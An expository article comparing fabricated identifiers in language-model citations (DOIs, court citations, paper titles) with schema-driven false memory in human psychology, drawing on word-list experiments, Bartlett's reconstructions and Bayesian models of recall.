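# Fabricated identifiers in language models compared with schema-driven false memory in people

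## Identifiers, fabrication and memory schemas

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes cite papers, web pages, court decisions and software packages that do not exist. Each of these citations contains an identifier, a string or name that people use to pick out exactly one thing. A model fabricates when it outputs an identifier that refers to nothing. Psychologists have long studied a similar-looking human error, in which people sincerely remember a word or an event that fits the occasion but was never part of it.

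Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinate or Memorize?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model cited a 2010 paper by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10. No such paper exists, but much of the reference has a real counterpart. The journal is real, and Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan wrote a marketing paper together in 2007, although the model got both their initials wrong. The invented title has the same first four words as "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", which Peter Fader, Bruce Hardie and Ka Lok Lee published in a different journal in 2005.

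Niimi infers that the model merged several real entries. The overlaps make that likely, though nobody can tell from the output alone which documents shaped it. The remaining details, a first issue that starts on page 1 and a ten-page article, are ordinary and match nothing in particular.

### The parts of an identifier

Most identifiers have slots, which are parts with their own rules. Some slots follow a pattern, so a reader with some experience can guess what goes in them. Others hold arbitrary values that somebody assigned, which a reader can't work out from general knowledge.

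The digital object identifier, or DOI, shows both. Publishers attach one to an article so that links to it keep working when the article moves. The International DOI Foundation's *Numbering*, a chapter of the system's handbook, sets out the syntax. A prefix comes first, made up of the number 10, a full stop and a code for the organisation that registers the DOI. After a slash comes a suffix, which that organisation chooses for itself and may use only once. (A newer handbook page, the DOI Foundation's *DOI Prefix*, leaves room for numbers other than 10.)

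The DOI 10.1016/j.jml.2020.104210 belongs to a review of false-memory research by Minyu Chang and Charles Brainerd. *An embedded computational framework of memory*, a paper on computer models of recall, cites the review as article 104210 in volume 119 of the *Journal of Memory and Language*, dated 2021. The code 1016 is Elsevier's, as the publisher's help page *Where can I find the DOI?* confirms, and anyone who has seen a few Elsevier DOIs could fill it in. The letters jml abbreviate the journal's name. The year is harder to infer because the review is dated 2021 but its DOI contains 2020. A person or program that carried the year over from the reference would write 10.1016/j.jml.2021.104210, which is well formed but is not the review's DOI.

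The same mismatch appears in three other articles from the journal in the same reference list. They are dated 2020, 2022 and 2025, but their DOIs contain 2019, 2021 and 2024. *Constructing your identifiers*, a guide from Crossref, an agency that registers DOIs for publishers, describes a scheme at Academic Press that combined a journal code, the year of acceptance and the order of acceptance. A similar scheme at Elsevier would explain the mismatch. The final number in the DOI is only partly arbitrary. Across the four articles it rises from 104071 through 104210 and 104300 to 104573, so a well-informed guesser would get the first three digits right and miss the rest. The journal has not always used this pattern. Its DOI for a 2002 article, 10.1016/S0749-596X(02)00013-X, follows a different scheme.

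The International DOI Foundation treats a DOI as an opaque string from which people should infer nothing. Crossref's earlier guide, which describes the Academic Press scheme, asked publishers for a consistent, logical system, but its current guide, *Constructing your DOIs*, recommends random suffixes. One reason is that services which notice a sequence may try to predict DOIs "that are not registered and may never be", which would be fabrication by pattern without a language model.

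Other identifiers divide differently between pattern and arbitrary assignment.

| Identifier | Example | Slots that follow a pattern | Arbitrary slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | 10.1016/j.jml.2020.104210 | 10, publisher code, journal letters, year (to within one) | Last digits of the article number |
| URL | A repository page with the path `uc/item/1mw196tn` | Protocol, host, the folders `uc/item` | The code `1mw196tn` |
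| US court citation | 954 F. Supp. 2d 282 (S.D.N.Y. 2013) | Reporter series, court, year, roughly the volume | First page |
| Docket number | 1:05-cv-08136 | Court office, year of filing, case type | Serial number |
| Package name | `python-dateutil` | Every part | None |
| Paper title | "Semantic and phonological false memory: A review of theory and data" | Every part | None |

The court citation and the docket number in the table both refer to *Authors Guild v. Google*. The decision is on page 282 of volume 954 of the *Federal Supplement*, second series, which contains opinions from federal trial courts. The docket number is the court's file number, and "cv" marks a civil case. Here too the year can mislead, because the authors sued in 2005 and the court decided the case in 2013.

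Package names and titles are different because they consist of ordinary words in ordinary combinations. Programmers install `python-dateutil` under that name but load it in their code as `dateutil`, and many other Python packages have no such prefix. The only way to tell which combination exists is to check the package registry. Titles also need not be unique. A 2021 conference abstract by Chang and Brainerd and a 2021 poster are both called *Semantic and Phonological False Memory*, the same title as the journal review. The poster's DOI, 10.48448/6mq7-p777, is of the random kind, so a program could easily produce a string in that format but could hardly arrive at the right one from general knowledge.

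### Fabrication and its neighbours

Many bad references cite a real paper but get some of its details wrong. In one record from Niimi's sample, GPT-4.1 correctly gave the title and first author of "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention", then added invented co-authors, a wrong venue and wrong page numbers. A reader can still find that paper by searching for its title. A reference is fabricated when the paper itself doesn't exist, as with "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data", which the model gave when asked for papers on another topic.

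A reference can also be accurate in every field and still not support the sentence that cites it. Checking the identifier will not reveal this, so somebody has to read the paper. A dead link, unlike a fabricated one, once led to a page that has since moved or vanished, so archived copies or older citations may still show that the page existed. DOIs make dead links less common but do not eliminate them, because Crossref depends on its members to update the links behind the DOIs.

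The line between corruption and fabrication is less clear than these cases suggest. GPT-4.1 also produced a reference to "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", by Ian Goodfellow and six others, in *Communications of the ACM*, dated 2023. The nearest real paper is "Generative adversarial networks", which Goodfellow and largely the same colleagues published in that journal in 2020. Niimi scored the record as a real paper with errors, but one could as easily score it as a fabrication, because no paper has that title. The choice depends largely on whether one counts titles or whole references. The title identifies no paper, though a charitable reader can work out from the whole reference which paper lies behind it.

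DOIs raise the same difficulty. One wrong digit may turn a real paper's DOI into a fabricated one that leads nowhere, or into the real DOI of another article. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, handle this by scoring nine fields of each reference separately. They found two kinds of error. Sometimes the author, title and venue are wrong together, as they would be if the model had substituted a different entry, and sometimes only one field is wrong. They also accept any genuine version of a paper, preprint or published. Otherwise, a correct reference to Chang and Brainerd's conference abstract would count as an incorrect reference to their journal article.

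### Two kinds of memory in a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The surrounding software picks one, usually from among the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the model again. After the partial DOI 10.1016/j.jml., the most probable tokens are those that begin a recent year, because a recent year followed nearly every similar string in the training data. At the last digits of the article number, the probability is spread over many candidates, unless the model retains some information about that particular DOI from training. The software still picks one, without checking a register of DOIs. The model will leave a blank only if a blank is a probable continuation.

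A model's parametric memory is whatever traces training left in its weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Its in-context memory is the text it is currently given, such as the user's question, a pasted document or web search results. The difference matters a good deal for arbitrary slots. If the prompt includes "119, 104210", the model can copy the article number into the DOI. Otherwise, it has to retrieve the number from its weights or guess.

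Web search is supposed to turn the harder task into the easier one. To test how far it does, Rao and Callison-Burch asked three models with web search for bibliographic references for 931 papers, giving only each paper's title and authors. Some papers were famous and had probably left traces in the models' weights, some had almost no citations, and others were very recent. Accuracy fell steeply from the famous papers to the recent ones, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the models relied heavily on parametric memory even when they could search.

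That reading is probably right in part, but one of the researchers' own checks complicates it. On papers about artificial intelligence, GPT-5 got 59.7% of fields right for 2025 papers and 34.6% for 2026 papers. Its training knowledge ended in October 2024, before either group appeared, so its weights can hardly account for the drop. Search engines had presumably not caught up with the newest papers, as the researchers suggest, so some of the overall decline reflects missing context rather than context the model neglected.

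### The vocabulary of false memory

Human memory also mixes stored detail with general expectation. *Semantic and episodic processes differently predict false memories in the DRM task* describes it as a system that reconstructs the past and adapts it to what the person already knows. This prior knowledge takes the form of schemas, which represent what things of a kind are usually like and which people use to fill gaps in memory. Someone who recalls a dentist's waiting room may well "remember" magazines on the table. A scholar has a schema for journal references too, with authors, a year, a volume and pages in their usual places.

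*Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* quotes an early classroom report of false recall, in which a person produces an item that nobody presented. The experimenter, Kirkpatrick, read ten words aloud to students. About a week later, many who had heard "thimble" and "knife" also listed "needle" and "fork". In false recognition, the person sees such an item on a test and says it was there before.

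Psychologists provoke both errors with lures, which are test items that were not in the study material but were chosen to fit it. In the standard word-list experiment, people study words such as *bed*, *tired* and *wake*, and the critical lure is *sleep*, which relates to all of them. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* reports that people accept such lures even after being told to avoid them. Lures can also fit in form rather than meaning, and the review *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* reports robust false memories for words that merely sound or look like the studied ones. These lures are relevant to fabricated identifiers because a false DOI resembles real ones in form and has almost no meaning.

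Falsely remembering *sleep* differs from fabricating a DOI because *sleep* is a real word that was only missing from a list, while the DOI does not exist. *False memories from nowhere* reports a closer parallel, in which participants falsely recognised made-up words.

Scoring a recognition test takes two proportions, which Sokolovič and Hofmann (2024), in *Mnemonic vs. Executive Contributions to the N400*, define in the usual way. The hit rate is the share of studied items to which a person correctly answers yes. The false-alarm rate is the share of new items to which the person wrongly answers yes. Neither is informative alone, as someone who says yes to everything has a perfect hit rate. Researchers therefore combine them in a measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

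d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, with 0.50 at 0, higher proportions positive and lower ones negative. A d′ of zero means no discrimination. For example, a person might say yes to 16 of 20 studied words, 2 of 20 unrelated new words and 12 of 20 lures. The hit rate is 0.80, and z(0.80) is 0.84. For the unrelated words, the false-alarm rate is 0.10 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so subtracting gives a d′ of 2.12. For the lures, the false-alarm rate is 0.60 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ is only 0.59. This person easily tells studied words from unrelated ones but has trouble telling them from lures.

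The measure applies to a language model if someone shows it a mixture of real and invented identifiers and asks which are genuine. It does not apply when the model writes a list of references without being given candidates, because the model has no new items to reject. In that case, one can compute only the share of its references that do not exist, which corresponds to false recall and is not equivalent to a human false-alarm rate.

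If fabricated identifiers follow the patterns of human false memory, errors should cluster where the general pattern is strong and the trace of the particular item is weak, and they should lean towards the typical value, as with 2021 in place of 2020. An editor or a checking program could look there first. But a system that had learned only which strings are common would make many of the same mistakes, so similar errors are weak evidence of a similar cause. Catching false references may not require the causes to match, provided the errors are predictable, but borrowing a remedy from psychology probably does.

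## How people remember things that fit but did not happen

Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, asked people to read a short Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and later write it down from memory. In the story, a young man goes to battle with a party of ghosts, feels nothing when an arrow hits him, and goes home and tells his neighbours. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. Bartlett chose the story partly because its events do not connect in the ways his English readers would expect. The same people wrote it out again after weeks, months or, in a few cases, years. Their versions, which he published in *Remembering* (1932), grew shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, hunting seals became fishing, and the black thing became foam or a departing soul.

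Bartlett attributed these changes to schemas, but Brewer and Nakamura, in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, point out that he consistently described schemas as organised and gave little further detail. His examples of schemas ranged from symmetrical figures to the convention that a story ends with a moral. He also gave examples of the changes but not how often they occurred, and for decades nobody replicated his results. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, did so by following his procedure closely and testing people after 15 minutes, one week and six months. People forgot much of the story, and a larger share of what they wrote was distorted as the delay grew. At long delays they also added statements that had no basis in the story.

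William Brewer and James Treyens (1981) asked students to wait in what looked like a graduate student's office, then took them elsewhere after about 35 seconds and asked what the office had contained. It had the expected desk and chair, and also a skull, but no books. Of 30 students who wrote down what they remembered, 29 listed the desk and the chair, 8 listed the skull and 9 listed books.

An office without books is unusual, so expectations were less reliable in that experiment than they usually are. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012), in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments*, instead used unaltered photographs of kitchens, offices, dining rooms, hotel rooms and streets. They first asked one group which objects they would expect in each kind of place, then tested other people's memory for the photographs. Participants made errors on 9% of the highly expected objects they listed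 and 18% of the less expected ones, although the missing books might suggest the opposite pattern. People did tend to add a typical object when it was absent, and 19% listed a tablecloth for a dining room that had none. But typical objects are rarely missing from ordinary scenes. When people named objects for a kind of place without seeing a photograph, their first answer was right 85% of the time.

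Schemas mislead people mainly when a case differs from the usual one, so a memory is not suspicious just because it seems typical. Experimenters who select unusual cases will find far more false memories than occur in everyday life.

### Word lists

In 1959 the psychologist James Deese read people 36 lists of 12 words. Each list consisted of the strongest associates of a word that was not on it, called the critical lure. When the lure was *needle*, 42% of people wrote it down, but nobody wrote down *butterfly* after hearing its associates. Deese found that most of the variation between lists depended on how often the words on a list bring the lure to mind when people free-associate, which researchers now call backward associative strength. Its correlation with false recall was 0.87.

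Deese also measured how strongly the words on a list evoke one another. Lists with stronger connections produced fewer false recalls in total, but the people who made errors more often recalled the same wrong word.

Few psychologists took up this work until Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995. In their first experiment, 36 students heard six of Deese's most effective lists and, after each one, wrote down the words they could remember without guessing. They recalled 65% of the studied words and 40% of the critical lures. In a second experiment, 30 students heard lists of 15 words. They recalled 62% of the studied words and 55% of the critical lures, and then took recognition tests.

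| Test word | "Yes" responses, first experiment | "Yes" responses, second experiment (lists already recalled once) |
|---|---|---|
| Studied words | 86% | 79% |
| Critical lures | 84% | 81% |
| Weakly related new words | 21% | Not tested |
| Unrelated new words | 2% | 11% |

The averages from the first experiment give a discrimination score (d′) of 3.13 between studied and unrelated words, but only 0.09 between studied words and critical lures. The students rejected nearly all the unrelated words but could barely tell the lures from words they had studied.

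In the second experiment, students also said yes to 16% of critical lures whose lists they had never heard, so part of the effect does not come from the lists. Huff, Bodner and Gretz (2020), in *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm*, note that false alarm rates for such lures are usually 5 to 7 percentage points higher than those for ordinary list words, perhaps because the lures tend to be more common and more concrete. A fair test therefore compares responses to the same lures after their own lists and after unrelated lists. On that comparison, hearing the lures' own lists still raised the rate of yes responses from 16% to 81%.

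The students were also confident. When Roediger and McDermott asked them whether they remembered the moment of hearing each word or only knew that it had been there, the students chose "remember" for about 72% of the lures they accepted, the same share as for the studied words. In later experiments with two speakers, people were willing to name the speaker who had said the lure. Vividness is evidently a poor guide to whether a memory is true, at least with these materials.

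Lists built in the same way differ greatly in how often they produce false recall. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. At least 60% of people recalled the lure for *window*, *sleep*, *smell* and *doctor*, but only about 10% did for *king*. In a larger set of 55 lists, false recall was 54% for *sweet* and 1% for *bitter*, although the words belong to the same domain and their lists overlap. Backward associative strength was again the best predictor (a correlation of 0.73). Lists that people remembered well produced fewer false recalls (a correlation of −0.43). Seven measured properties of the lists and lures together accounted for about 68% of the variation, so psychologists can predict these errors fairly well from word-association data, but not by looking at the lists. The low rate for *king* remains puzzling, because the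 words on its list evoke *king* quite strongly.

### Activation, gist and source

Roediger, McDermott and others use activation-monitoring theory to explain the word-list errors in two steps. First, hearing *bed*, *tired*, *wake* and the other words on the list partly activates related words in memory, including *sleep*. Each word adds to the activation of *sleep*, and some people consciously think of it. Second, at the test, *sleep* seems familiar and the person has to decide why. Someone who takes the familiarity as a sign of having heard the word forms a false memory. According to the theory, a person can avoid the error at either step, by activating *sleep* less or by checking more carefully why it seems familiar.

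The second step comes from Marcia Johnson and colleagues' broader theory of source monitoring. They proposed that people infer where a memory came from, rather than reading its origin from a label. People base the inference on the memory's qualities, such as how much sound and visual detail it has, and on whether it makes sense. A word someone heard usually comes back with more of that detail than a word they only thought of. The inference fails when an imagined item has unusually rich detail or when the person doesn't look for detail at all.

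Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory attributes the error to two kinds of memory trace. People store a verbatim trace of each word, with details such as the voice, and separately a gist trace of what the words mean together. The lure has no verbatim trace because nobody presented it, but it matches the gist very closely. Someone who relies on gist therefore accepts it, while someone who retrieves the verbatim traces can accept the studied words because they remember them being presented, and may also notice that *sleep* is not among them.

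In this theory, verbatim traces fade faster than gist, so false memories should outlast true ones, and they often do. Payne (2009), in *The role of sleep in false memory formation*, cites an experiment by McDermott in which people tested after two days recalled a larger proportion of the critical lures than of the studied words. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) report several studies in which correct recall declined over time while false recall stayed high or even increased. In *Bartlett revisited*, recall of the studied words also fell markedly when each person learned the list from the previous person's recall, but it held steady when the same person recalled a list repeatedly.

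Association and gist are hard to separate with ordinary lists, because words that evoke the same lure usually share a theme as well. Researchers avoid this problem by using ambiguous lures. *Autumn* and *stumble* both evoke *fall*, but a list that mixes words related to its two meanings has no single theme. Such lists produce false memories about as readily as ordinary ones, which supports association. The results on delay are easier to explain by gist. Huff and colleagues conclude from work of this kind that both mechanisms can contribute.

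The disagreement matters for identifiers because a DOI has almost no meaning, so there is little gist to extract. Someone who misremembers one is more likely to be relying on associations between strings, such as which letters usually follow a publisher's code. Fuzzy-trace theory would still apply if the general form of DOIs counts as a gist, but that stretches the term beyond its ordinary use.

### Reconstruction as a weighted average

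None of these theories specifies exactly how far a memory should move towards the typical case. Janellen Huttenlocher and colleagues proposed a formula for simple quantities such as position and size. In four experiments, Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan showed people a dot in a circle and asked them to report where it had been. People mentally divided the circle into quadrants and placed the dot too close to the centre of its quadrant. The researchers proposed that people combined an imprecise memory of the dot with knowledge of the region it belonged to.

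Hemmer and Steyvers (2009), in *A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory*, write the combination as a weighted average:

estimate = w × category mean + (1 − w) × remembered value

w = category precision ÷ (category precision + n × memory precision)

Precision is one divided by the variance, so it is high when values cluster tightly. The category precision describes how similar its members are, the memory precision describes how exact the memory is, and n is the number of samples a person draws from memory. If prior knowledge and new evidence both have bell-shaped distributions, the formula follows from Bayes' rule, which states how to combine them.

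In one of their simulations, the category mean is 0.5, on a scale where 1 fills the screen, the category precision is 20 and the memory precision is 50. Suppose a person sees a small object and a single sample from memory gives its size as 0.2. Then w, the weight given to the category mean, is 20 ÷ 70, or about 0.29, and the estimate is 0.29 × 0.5 + 0.71 × 0.2, or about 0.29. The person remembers the object as over 40% larger than the sample indicates. With four samples that average 0.2, w falls to 0.09 and the estimate to 0.23. If the category were much more uniform, with a precision of 200, a single sample would give w = 0.8 and an estimate of 0.44, which mostly reflects the average size of such objects.

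This bias towards the category mean makes estimates more accurate on average, because most objects are near the mean, but it makes estimates of unusual objects less accurate. With a category precision of 20 and a memory precision of 50, the average squared error is 1 ÷ 70, or 0.014, for the combined estimate and 1 ÷ 50, or 0.020, for memory alone.

Hemmer and Steyvers tested the idea with pictures of fruits, vegetables and abstract blue shapes. A first group of 18 students judged how large each fruit or vegetable usually looks. Another 25 students studied pictures at various sizes and later reproduced the sizes with a slider. They overestimated the sizes of small objects and underestimated those of large ones. Knowledge of both the particular object and its category influenced their estimates. For example, a large strawberry is still small for a fruit, so knowledge of strawberries pulls the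 estimate down while knowledge of fruit pulls it up.

Under the simple formula, the category should have affected estimates of the abstract shapes least, because people knew least about them, but it affected those estimates most. For every 0.10 increase in size, the average error moved about 0.04 towards underestimation for shapes, compared with 0.01 for fruits and 0.02 for vegetables. Hemmer and Steyvers suggest that people also form less exact memories of unfamiliar things and therefore rely more on the category. Their revised model, which includes this link, reproduced the general pattern.

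Duffy (2006) found the drift in five- and seven-year-olds, and the spread of sizes affected their answers as the model predicts. The drift seems to arise in memory rather than perception, because people do not show it when they judge a line that is still in view. It is less certain that people compute anything like Bayes' rule. In experiments with figures from two categories of different average size, people's answers moved towards the average of all the figures rather than the average of the right category, and also towards the figure shown just before. A person who blended recent experience into each answer would give much the same answers.

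Names and codes can't be meaningfully averaged the way sizes can, but Bayes' rule still applies to them as a choice between alternatives. Suppose that someone half remembers the DOI of Chang and Brainerd's review, which was dated 2021 but has 2020 in its DOI. If the person expects the two years to match nine times out of ten, the odds favour 2021 by nine to one. A faint memory of the DOI triples the odds of 2020, but 2021 is still favoured by three to one, so the person writes the wrong year. For the last digits of the article number, no value is more typical than another, so only the memory trace can help. *A Bayesian Account of Memory for Text* applies similar reasoning to prose, with a model that predicts which words people will remember from a passage, correctly or not.

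### Recombined parts and unusual items

People also form false memories by combining parts of things they did see. In a typical experiment on conjunction errors, participants study compound words such as *blackmail* and *jailbird*, then see *blackbird*, which they did not study. They mistakenly recognize these recombined words more often than words with only one studied part, and recognize words with one studied part more often than entirely new words. Mark Reinitz and colleagues found the same ordering in 1992 with faces that combined features from different studied faces.

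The usual explanation is that the parts feel familiar, while memory for which parts went together is separate and less reliable. Someone who remembers that *black* came from *blackmail* can reject *blackbird*. Otherwise *blackbird* seems familiar, and there is no obvious reason to reject it. The invented references in Niimi's sample look similar because they combine real journals and real authors.

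Schemas influence which combinations people accept. Lew and Howe showed people objects in odd places, such as a pan on a stool in a kitchen. At the test, people who were shown the pan on the stove were more likely to wrongly accept that they had seen it there than people who were shown it in another odd place, such as the floor. In a recall task, people remembered objects better if they had seen them in odd places, but were also more likely to misremember them as being in their usual places. A scholar might similarly remember an unusual paper but assign it to the journal where such papers normally appear.

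This better memory for the unusual is a common finding, particularly in recognition. Kathy Pezdek and colleagues placed 16 objects in an office or a preschool classroom, half of them unexpected in that room, and people recalled and recognised the unexpected objects better. Lew and Howe cite similar results for stories, scenes and descriptions of people. When asked whether they saw an object, people may well say yes to most typical objects that were present, but they also say yes to many that were not, so their answers are less informative. They have little reason to say yes to an odd object unless they saw it.

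Brewer and Treyens found that people recalled expected objects better, whereas Pezdek and colleagues found better memory for unexpected ones. Part of the disagreement comes from the mix of objects, since Brewer and Treyens's office contained few unexpected objects and Pezdek and colleagues used equal numbers of each. Guessing probably matters too, because someone who lists a desk gets credit for it whether or not they remember it. Using unaltered photographs, Steyvers and Hemmer found that people remembered both very common and unique objects better than those in between.

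### What reduces false memory

A warning reduces false memories if it is specific. In 1997 David Gallo and colleagues told one group to avoid false alarms in general and explained the word-list illusion to another before the lists began. Only the explanation reduced false recognition of the related words missing from the lists, and even then many errors remained. Warnings given after the lists have much less effect. An earlier warning seems to work better because people who know about the illusion can work out the missing word while they listen and note its absence. Jeffrey Neuschatz and colleagues found in 2003 that warnings work well only when the missing word is easy to identify.

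Repeated study and longer exposure can reduce false recall. McDermott found that five rounds of study and recall reduced false recall from more than half of the lures to about a third. She and Jason Watson also varied how long each word stayed on the screen. False recall fell from about 30% at a quarter of a second to about half that at three seconds or more, while correct recall rose. False recall was also low when words appeared for only about a fiftieth of a second, presumably because people took in too little of the list to think of the lure.

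Repeating a list does not always reduce false recognition, however. Aaron Benjamin (2001) presented lists either once or three times. People who could take their time at the test made fewer false recognitions after three presentations than after one, but people who had to answer quickly made more. Activation-monitoring theory predicts this result. Repetition makes the lure more familiar and also strengthens the exact memory people could use to reject it, but using that memory takes time.

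Distinctive encoding means studying each item in a way that sets it apart from the others, for example with a picture or in an unusual typeface. Huff and colleagues had people solve an anagram to find each word on a list, while a control group just read the words. Solving anagrams increased correct recognition and reduced false recognition of both critical lures and other related words. The researchers estimate that this happened partly because people took in less information that favoured the lures, and partly because they were stricter at the test, apparently because they expected a genuine memory of a word to include solving its anagram.

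### Predictions for any system that fills gaps from schemas

These experiments concern words, rooms and sizes, but the explanations for their results are general enough to apply to anything that fills gaps in its memory with what is usual. If a person or program reconstructs identifiers this way, its errors should have the following features.

- Wrong values should lie closer to the typical value than the right ones do. The drift should be strongest for obscure items, as it was for the abstract shapes, because their traces are weakest.
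- Slots that follow a pattern should survive and arbitrary slots should fail. A reconstructed DOI would have the right publisher code and the wrong final digits. Where the true value of a patterned slot is an exception, the usual value should replace it.
- Genuine parts should recombine. Real authors should turn up with real journals they never published in, and more often with journals that suit their subject than with unsuitable ones.
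- On a recognition test, false identifiers that fit what the system has learned should win acceptance more often than false identifiers that do not. The fair comparison is the one for critical lures, with the same false item tested after related and after unrelated material.
- Stronger exact memory and stricter monitoring should each reduce errors. Repeated exposure should help most when the system has a chance to check its answer, and could do harm when it has none. Unusual items should be easier to tell from false ones than ordinary items are. Of all these features, that last one is perhaps the hardest to explain for a system that has learned only which strings are common, since such a system should do worst on whatever is rare.

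## How a language model fills in an identifier it has not memorised

According to activation-monitoring theory, a false memory forms in two steps, when a word comes to mind and the person then fails to reject it. Fabricating an identifier also takes two steps. The model produces a candidate string that fits the slots, then fails to withhold it. These steps depend on different things, so a model may guess often or rarely, whether it knows a lot or a little.

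### Producing a candidate

A model gives a whole string a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, each computed from everything before it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, write this out for tokens, but one can also group the tokens into slots. For the DOI of Chang and Brainerd's review, 10.1016/j.jml.2020.104210, the product is:

P(DOI) = P(10.) × P(1016/ | 10.) × P(j.jml. | 10.1016/) × P(2020. | 10.1016/j.jml.) × P(104210 | 10.1016/j.jml.2020.)

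The vertical bar means "given". Every factor also depends on the prompt, which in this example contains the review's title, authors, journal and year (2021). The table splits up the article number and gives illustrative probabilities for two imaginary models, one that retains nothing about this DOI and one that has memorised it.

| Next part of the DOI | Probability if not memorised | Probability if memorised |
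|---|---|---|
| 10. | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1016/ | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| j.jml. | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2020. | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 104 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Whole DOI | 0.0011 | 0.89 |

The first model writes the DOI correctly up to and including the journal letters about 95 times in 100, because it learned that part from thousands of other DOIs. If it gives the wrong year, 2021, a probability of 0.65, it writes that year about twice as often as the right one. It has almost no information about the last three digits, and even after the right year it gets all three right only once in 250 attempts. The chance that it writes the whole DOI correctly is about one in 900.

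Yet no single token looks improbable. The least likely ones, the last two digits, have a probability of 0.1, and people writing ordinary prose often choose words that a model rates lower than that. What gives the model's ignorance away is that the other nine digits are just as likely, and this does not show in the finished string. (Some models process digits in groups of three. The ending 210 would then be one token with a probability of 0.004, but its competitors would be about as unlikely.)

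If someone repeats the request, the prefix should therefore stay the same while the ending changes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example with a date in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer with a day and month only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The format was right each time, but all three dates were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

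Titles have no arbitrary digits, but models get them wrong in a similar way because many titles suit a given author about equally well. Kalai's 2001 dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University was titled "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". When the researchers asked for its title, GPT-4o produced "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university and the year 2002. DeepSeek and Llama, a model from Meta, each produced another plausible title, with the wrong university and a later year.

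This arithmetic produces two of the features that the experiments on people led us to expect: answers drift towards the usual value, and errors are concentrated in the arbitrary slots. It requires only a record of which strings tend to follow which.

### How familiar a paper has to be

A model produces the probabilities in the table's second column only if it has a strong trace of the particular item. Niimi used citation counts to try to find out how strong that trace must be, assuming that a much-cited paper has appeared many times in the training data. The invented paper on RFM analysis was an introductory example. For the study itself, Niimi chose 20 topics in computer science and asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each. The prompt had fields for author, year, title, journal, volume, number and pages, and Niimi told the model to leave a field empty if it was unsure. Niimi checked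 all 100 references by hand on Google Scholar and scored each as fully correct (2), partly correct (1) or nonexistent (0).

Nineteen of the papers did not exist. The study's average scores imply that about 17 references were correct in every detail and that the other 64 or so were to real papers but contained at least one error.

For the 81 real papers, Niimi also computed a similarity score between GPT-4.1's reference and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. On the fitted line, a paper with ten times as many citations scores about 0.20 higher. Scores were also more consistent for highly cited papers, with the variance around the line among the most-cited third roughly a third of that among the least-cited.

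Niimi infers that the model begins to shift from assembling plausible references to recalling specific ones when a paper has about 90 citations, and that it recalls them almost word for word above 1,248. The model reproduced the reference for the paper at the upper threshold, "Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data", nearly perfectly, and did the same for a paper with tens of thousands of citations and 12 authors. The upper threshold is not firm, however. It is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect matches on a graph. The regression line predicts a similarity of only about 0.76 at that point, and the four faulty references Niimi examines are all for papers with more than 2,600 citations.

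| Real paper | Citations | True venue, volume and year | GPT-4.1's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Generative adversarial networks" | 19,612 | *Communications of the ACM* 63, 2020 | *Communications of the ACM* 66, 2023 |
| "Retrieval-augmented generation for knowledge-intensive NLP tasks" | 12,218 | *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* 33, 2020 | *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* 11, 2023 |
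| "Switch transformers" | 3,143 | *Journal of Machine Learning Research* 23, 2022 | *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* 36, 2023 |
| "Self-supervised learning: Generative or contrastive" | 2,613 | *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* 35, 2021 | *Neural Networks* 163, 2023 |

The years in all four references have changed to 2023. The model may have copied that year from the prompt, which asked for recent papers and had 2023 in the year field of its sample entry. The change is therefore not clear evidence of drift towards a typical recent year.

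GPT-4.1 chose volume numbers that match the year it gave, 2023. *Communications of the ACM* reached volume 63 in 2020 and *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* reached volume 33, so volumes 66 and 36 are right for 2023. The year comes before the volume in the prompt's format, so GPT-4.1 had already written 2023 when it chose each volume. Each conditional probability depends on what the model has already written, so an early mistake changes the later probabilities. The details of the resulting reference agree with one another, and a reader who checks it only for consistency will find nothing wrong.

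GPT-4.1's reference based on the 2020 paper "Generative adversarial networks" has the invented title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Goodfellow and colleagues had also published "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014, and other researchers have written much-cited overviews of the subject. The reference combines "Nets" from the 2014 paper, the journal of the 2020 paper and a subtitle that would suit one of the overviews. Niimi calls this memory interference. A strong trace of one paper evidently gives limited protection against such errors when the model has equally strong traces of similar papers.

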